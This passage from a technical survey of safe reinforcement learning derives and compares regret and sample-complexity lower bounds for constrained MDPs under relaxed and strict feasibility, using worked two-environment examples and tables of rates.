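Known bounds for drifting CMDPs are further from this limit. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) uses one budget for changes in transitions, rewards and constraints, and another for changes in the optimal policy. It assumes that the learner knows upper bounds on both. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (2023) drops this assumption for linear CMDPs. Its regret and violation are of order T^(7/8)·B^(1/4), with an extra factor of 1 + 1/ρ. A second method, based on convex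 optimisation, reduces the dependence on T to T^(3/4). Ignoring factors for the horizon and the number of features, these rates are about 178,000 and 32,000 for B = 1 and a million episodes, compared with 10,000 for the lower bound.

Both papers bound only signed violation. To keep every episode safe, a learner would also need a bound on v, because otherwise it cannot determine how long a certified policy will stay within the limit.

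## Lower bounds on what safety during learning must cost

Even when costs have fixed averages, the regret bounds for safe learners contain factors of 1/d or 1/ρ that are absent from the bounds for unconstrained learners. Those bounds describe particular algorithms, so a better algorithm might remove the factors. Ruling this out requires a lower bound, which proves that every learner with a given safety guarantee must lose at least a certain amount in some environment. That amount depends on whether every policy played during learning must be safe or only the one returned at the end.

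### Two environments that look alike

The proofs compare two environments that the learner can tell apart only slowly. Suppose the cost limit b is 0.5 and the action with the highest reward has a cost of either 0.5 or 0.51. Always playing that action is the best permitted policy if its cost is 0.5, but unsafe if its cost is 0.51. A learner that must be safe in both cases has to play that action less often until it has enough data to tell them apart, which loses reward if the true cost is 0.5.

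The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how well one observation distinguishes the two environments. For observed costs of 0 or 1 with means 0.5 and 0.5 + ε, it is about 2ε², or 0.0002 for ε = 0.01. Divergences add across plays, so 1,000 plays give 0.2. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between the two environments by at most √(0.2/2) ≈ 0.32. A learner that holds back with probability 0.95 when the action is unsafe therefore also holds back with probability at least 0.63 when the action is the best one permitted.

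### When only the returned policy has to be safe

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, study learners that use a simulator, so no real violations occur during learning. They ask how many samples a learner needs to return a policy π̂ with R(π̂) ≥ R(π⋆) − ε. Relaxed feasibility requires C(π̂) ≤ b + ε, which lets π̂ exceed the limit b slightly, while strict feasibility requires C(π̂) ≤ b.

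Rewards and costs are discounted over an infinite horizon by a factor γ per step, so totals lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which plays the role of H. Up to logarithms, the number of samples is

SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) under relaxed feasibility and SA/((1 − γ)⁵ρ²ε²) under strict feasibility.

The relaxed rate matches the lower bound for problems without constraints, so a constraint that the returned policy may exceed by ε does not increase the rate. The strict rate is larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)ρ)², where (1 − γ)ρ is the Slater margin as a share of the largest possible total cost. A margin of 0.1 on this scale means 100 times as many samples.

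The two-action example shows why the number of samples needed depends on the margin ρ. Suppose the learner overestimates the cost of the safe action by 0.01 and knows everything else exactly. To stay within the limit according to its estimates, it plays the risky action with probability 0.24/0.49 ≈ 0.49 instead of 0.5, and loses about 0.01 in reward. If the two actions cost 0.45 and 0.55, so that ρ is 0.05, the same error lowers the probability to 0.04/0.09 ≈ 0.44 and the loss is about 0.056. The same error in cost therefore loses more reward when the margin is smaller. To keep the loss below ε, the learner must know the costs to within an amount proportional to ρε, which requires a number of samples proportional to 1/(ρε)².

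The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues handles both cases by changing the limit it plans for. It estimates the transitions from the simulator, then alternates between solving an unconstrained problem and adjusting λ, and returns a mixture of the resulting policies. For relaxed feasibility it plans for a limit of b + 3ε/8. Even if the true problem has no slack, the loosened one has slack of order ε, which keeps λ bounded whatever the value of ρ. For strict feasibility it plans for a limit below b by an amount of order (1 − γ)ρε. The tightening has to be this small because each unit of it can reduce the reward by up to about 1/((1 − γ)ρ), and the errors in estimated cost have to be smaller still. The learner need not know ρ in advance, because it can estimate ρ to within 20 per cent with about SA/((1 − γ)³ρ²) further samples, which is never more than the strict rate.

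### Why no algorithm can avoid the factor

The matching lower bound for strict feasibility uses SA + 1 environments. The learner walks down a binary tree to one of S + 1 gates. Behind each gate, it can take a route that is very safe and earns nothing, or enter a state that gives a reward at every step until the process leaves at random. The gates are the same except for slight differences in how long the process stays in the rewarding state.

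In the reference environment, one known gate is slightly better than the rest. In each of the other SA environments, a single action behind some other gate is better still and uses less of the cost limit. The difference in value is of order (1 − γ)ρε, far too small to matter to a learner that only needs reward within ε of the best. But the lower cost lets the best policy choose the rewarding route more often, which raises its total reward by order ε, so a learner that misses this action fails. A learner also breaks the limit if it uses the action in the reference environment as often as is allowed in the environment where that action is better.

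The learner has to test each of the SA state-action pairs to an accuracy of (1 − γ)ρε, and each test takes about 1/(1 − γ)³ samples divided by the square of that accuracy. Multiplying by SA gives the strict rate. The theorem holds when ε is small enough and γ is close enough to 1, and the threshold for γ depends on the number of states.

### The same rates without a simulator

Liu and colleagues, in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, obtain the corresponding rates for a learner that has to reach each state by acting:

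| | Returned policy may exceed b by ε | Returned policy must respect b |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from a simulator | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ρ²ε²) |
| Episodes of online learning | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ρ²ε²) |
| Either, for S = 20, A = 5, horizon 10, ρ = 1, ε = 0.1 | 10 million | 1 billion |

The two rows list different quantities. An episode provides H samples, but transitions in the episodic model may differ from step to step, so the learner has H times as many probabilities to estimate. The two factors of H cancel, so the number of samples per unknown distribution is the same. The relaxed online rate matches a lower bound for episodic problems. For the strict rate, Liu and colleagues rely on the simulator lower bound for discounted problems, which supports the rate by analogy but does not prove it for episodes.

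These rates are therefore no worse for online learning than for learning from a simulator, but only because the learner may violate the constraint during training. A strictly feasible result guarantees only that the policy deployed after training satisfies the constraint.

Zuo and Stradi report the same 1/ρ² under strict feasibility in bounds for long-run average rewards and for discounted linear models, again without requiring safe data collection. Having several constraints also increases the number of samples needed. According to Vaswani and colleagues, estimating the rewards and the costs of K constraints adds a factor of only log(K + 1). They also round λ to a grid in their proof, and with K multipliers the number of grid points grows exponentially in K. The proof uses only the logarithm of that number, so the same argument would add a factor of about K. Liu and colleagues leave several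 constraints to future research.

### When every episode has to be safe

A learner that must keep every policy within the limit faces the accuracy problem and is also restricted in what data it may collect. For bandits, Pacchiano and colleagues proved that expected regret must be at least of order max(√T, (1 − r₀)/d²), where r₀ is the baseline's reward and the second term applies once T is large enough. With d = 0.05 and constants ignored, the second term is 360 if r₀ = 0.1 and 40 if r₀ = 0.9. It is smaller for a good baseline because a learner that keeps playing one loses little reward.

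That result left two questions open. Its √T term does not depend on a margin, although the upper bound for OPB is √T/d. Zuo and Stradi also point out that d = ρ in the environments used to derive the 1/d² term, so those environments cannot show which of the two margins matters.

Zuo and Stradi answered both questions in October 2026. Suppose d ≤ ρ ≤ 1/8 and T ≥ 1/(dρ), and consider any learner that, in every environment with these margins, keeps all T episodes safe with probability at least 1 − δ, for δ up to 1/16. Then in some environment its regret is, with probability at least 3/4 − 2δ, at least of order

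√T/ρ + 1/(dρ).

The proof uses one pair of environments for each term. Each environment has one state, one step, three actions and b = 0.5, and the learner knows the baseline's cost exactly. The table uses d = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and a million episodes.

| Pair | Action | Reward | Cost in environment 1 | Cost in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the limit | Baseline | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| | High-reward action | 1 | 0.500125 | 0.5 |
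| | Safest action | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Swapped costs | Baseline | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| | Left action | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| | Right action | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

### The cost of staying just below the limit

In the pair near the limit, the high-reward action has cost b + ε in environment 1 and cost b in environment 2, where ε = 1/(8√T). Each play of this action adds at most 4ε² = 1/(16T) to the divergence between the two environments, so T plays add at most 1/16. The learner must therefore behave almost the same way in both environments.

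To be safe in environment 1, the learner has to offset the excess in every episode. It loses the least reward by playing the safest action with probability ε/(ε + ρ), which is 0.125 per cent here. Environment 2 has no excess to offset, so each such play there wastes 0.5 in reward. Over a million episodes this adds up to about 620, compared with about 310 from the general bound, √T/(32ρ).

This is why ρ appears in the √T term instead of d. A learner that knew only the baseline would have to play it in 1.2 per cent of episodes and would lose about 6,200. Once the learner has found the safest action, it can be much less cautious.

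The result changes if some violation is allowed. A learner that always plays the high-reward action has no regret in environment 2 and exceeds the limit by a total of 125, or √T/8, in environment 1. Stradi and colleagues had already proved that regret must be of order √T/ρ for every learner whose positive violation grows more slowly than √T. OptCMDP avoids the factor 1/ρ because its violation is of order √T.

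Environment 2 does not change with the length of the run, so a safe learner's regret in this one environment keeps growing like √T. It is hard because its best policy lies exactly at the limit, as in every CMDP whose limit rules out a better policy. If the high-reward action cost 0.4 instead, the learner could certify it once its confidence radius fell to 0.1. With the radius √(ln(HSAT/δ)/n) from the first section and δ = 0.05, this takes ln(3 · 10⁶/0.05)/0.1², or about 1,800 plays, after which the learner would have no further regret.

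### The cost of finding a safer policy

In the pair with swapped costs, the left action is the safest in environment 1 and unsafe in environment 2, and the right action is the reverse. Averaged over the two environments, either action costs 0.55. A policy that is safe in both environments must also be safe on average, so if it plays the two actions with total probability p,

(1 − p) · 0.49 + p · 0.55 ≤ 0.5, which gives p ≤ 1/6.

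In general, p is at most 2d/(ρ + 2d). Each play of these actions contributes order ρ² to the divergence, and the learner may play them only about a d/ρ fraction of the time, so each episode contributes order dρ. The learner therefore needs about 1/(dρ) episodes to learn which action is safe, and it mostly plays the poor baseline until then.

For observed costs of 0 or 1, each play provides at most 0.19 nats of information. To choose the wrong action with probability at most 0.05, a learner needs an average of at least 14 plays, which take at least 83 episodes at one play every six episodes. The learner incurs regret of at least 5/6 in each episode, or about 69 in total. The published constant, 1/(1152dρ), is much looser and amounts to less than one unit of regret here, so the theorem establishes the rate but gives little indication of the size of the term. Conservative bandits, where reward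 must stay above a floor, have a similar fixed term of order K/(αμ₀).

### What the two terms amount to

The regret of MA-OPS has the form √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), up to logarithms and factors of S, A and H. With d = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and T = 10⁶, these terms are 10⁴ and 10³ without constants, while the earlier bounds of order √T/d give 10⁵. A poor baseline therefore need not add to regret throughout the run.

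The fixed term exceeds the √T term only when T is below 1/d², which is 10,000 episodes for d = 0.01 and a million for d = 0.001. A small baseline margin therefore matters most in short runs, where the learner may not finish its search for a safer policy.

In both pairs of environments, the rewards are fixed in advance and only the costs vary. The bound therefore holds even for a learner that knows all the rewards, and rewards that change arbitrarily do not worsen the dependence on T, d and ρ. Because the environments are three-armed bandits, the bound also applies to OPB. OPB's √T/d rate is the best possible up to logarithms if the baseline has the largest margin.

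These results are consistent with the rates for a returned policy. A mixture of all the policies a safe learner has played is also safe, and its reward falls short by Regret(T)/T. If regret is √T/ρ, the shortfall reaches ε when T = 1/(ρε)², which matches the dependence on ρ and ε under strict feasibility. Requiring safety in every episode therefore adds only the regret from the search, and bringing the resulting shortfall below ε takes about 1/(dρε) more episodes. With ρ = ε = 0.1, that added number exceeds 1/(ρε)² = 10,000 only if d is below 0.01.

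### Safe exploration without a reward

In reward-free learning, where the user specifies the reward only after exploration, safety can add almost nothing to the number of episodes needed. The bound for SRF-UCRL is an example, though the method may take unsafe steps while it explores.

The same can hold with zero violation. Suppose the learner wants to know the cost of an action to within ε, the true cost is exactly b, and the baseline costs b − d. As with OPB, a learner whose confidence width is w may play the action with probability d/(d + w), so each play takes 1 + w/d episodes on average. After n plays the width is about √(L/n), where L is a logarithmic factor. Reaching a width of ε takes L/ε² plays, and the total number of episodes is about

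L/ε² + 2L/(dε).

The second term is the loss due to safety. It equals 2ε/d times the first term, which is 8 per cent for d = 0.25 and ε = 0.01, and 0.8 per cent for the same d and ε = 0.001. Losses are high in the early episodes, when w is large, but these episodes become a small part of a long run.

An unsafe action takes longer to explore, but the learner can also estimate its reward less accurately. In the two-action example, a safe policy plays the risky action at most half the time, so an error of 2ε in that action's estimated reward changes the policy's reward by at most ε. A learner without a constraint needs an error of at most ε, because its best policy might be to always play the risky action. Tolerating twice the error cuts the number of plays needed to a quarter. If the baseline is the safe action, the constrained learner can play the risky action in every second episode, so it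 needs half as many episodes as the unconstrained learner. With a baseline margin of 0.05, it can play the risky action in only one episode in six, so it needs 1.5 times as many.

None of this contradicts the lower bounds. Reward-free learning does not count reward lost during exploration, whereas regret counts every episode spent on the baseline. The calculation also allows the final policy to exceed the limit by order ε. A strictly safe final policy would require accuracy of order ρε, which would bring back the factor 1/ρ². The advantage also disappears if ε is not small compared with d, because the part of the bound due to safety then exceeds the rest.

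### Identifying the best safe arm

A learner may instead have to identify the arm with the highest reward among those whose cost is at most b, with an error probability of at most δ. The learner must then play each arm often enough to rule out the smallest change to that arm's average reward and cost that would change the correct answer. The two-environment argument turns this requirement into a lower bound on the number of plays of each arm.

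Let g be the distance between an arm's cost and b, and Δ the distance between its reward and that of the best safe arm. Ignoring constants and a factor of ln(1/δ), the learner needs the following numbers of plays:

| Arm | What the learner must rule out | Plays needed |
|---|---|---|
| Best safe arm | That its cost is above b | 1/g² |
| Unsafe arm with a higher reward | That its cost is within b | 1/g² |
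| Safe arm with a lower reward | That its reward is the highest | 1/Δ² |
| Unsafe arm with a lower reward | Both errors at once | 1/(g² + Δ²) |

The best safe arm must also be played enough times to show that its reward is higher than the runner-up's. With a limit of b = 0.5, costs of 0 or 1 and δ = 0.05, confirming that an arm is safe takes at least 530 plays on average if its cost is 0.45, and about 13,200 if its cost is 0.49. If its cost is exactly 0.5, no finite number of plays is enough. Safe-LUCB has this problem when its safety gap is zero. Mixtures avoid it because a learner can keep the mixture's average cost slightly below the limit and lose only a little reward.

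If the learner must also keep the expected cost of every round within b, unsafe arms take longer to rule out. An arm with a cost of b + g can be played at most d/(d + g) of the time, so 1/g² plays take about 1/g² + 1/(dg) rounds. The risky action in the two-action example needs at least about 20 plays, which take 41 rounds with d = 0.25 and 122 with d = 0.05. Zuo and Stradi mention a 2025 method by Gangrade and colleagues for a related task with unknown linear constraints. It finds an action with nearly the largest margin, or detects that no action is safe, while controlling the positive violation.

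### The unsettled dependence on states and steps

Because the environments of Zuo and Stradi have one state and one step, their bound does not show how regret depends on S or H. The strict-feasibility rate suggests a bound that includes both. If SAH⁵/(ρ²ε²) episodes are necessary in the episodic setting, then a learner with zero violation must have regret of at least order √(SAH⁵T)/ρ. Otherwise, the mixture of its past policies would be strictly feasible and ε-optimal after fewer episodes than necessary. The leading term for MA-OPS is H³S√(AT)/ρ, which is larger by a factor of √(SH). With 20 states and 10 steps, that factor is about 14, so MA-OPS would need about 200 times as many episodes as a learner that matched the bound to reach the same average regret.

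The range for the fixed term is much wider. With 5 actions and d = ρ = 1, the upper bound H⁵S³A/(dρ) is 4 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. No bound yet shows how much of that a safe learner could avoid.
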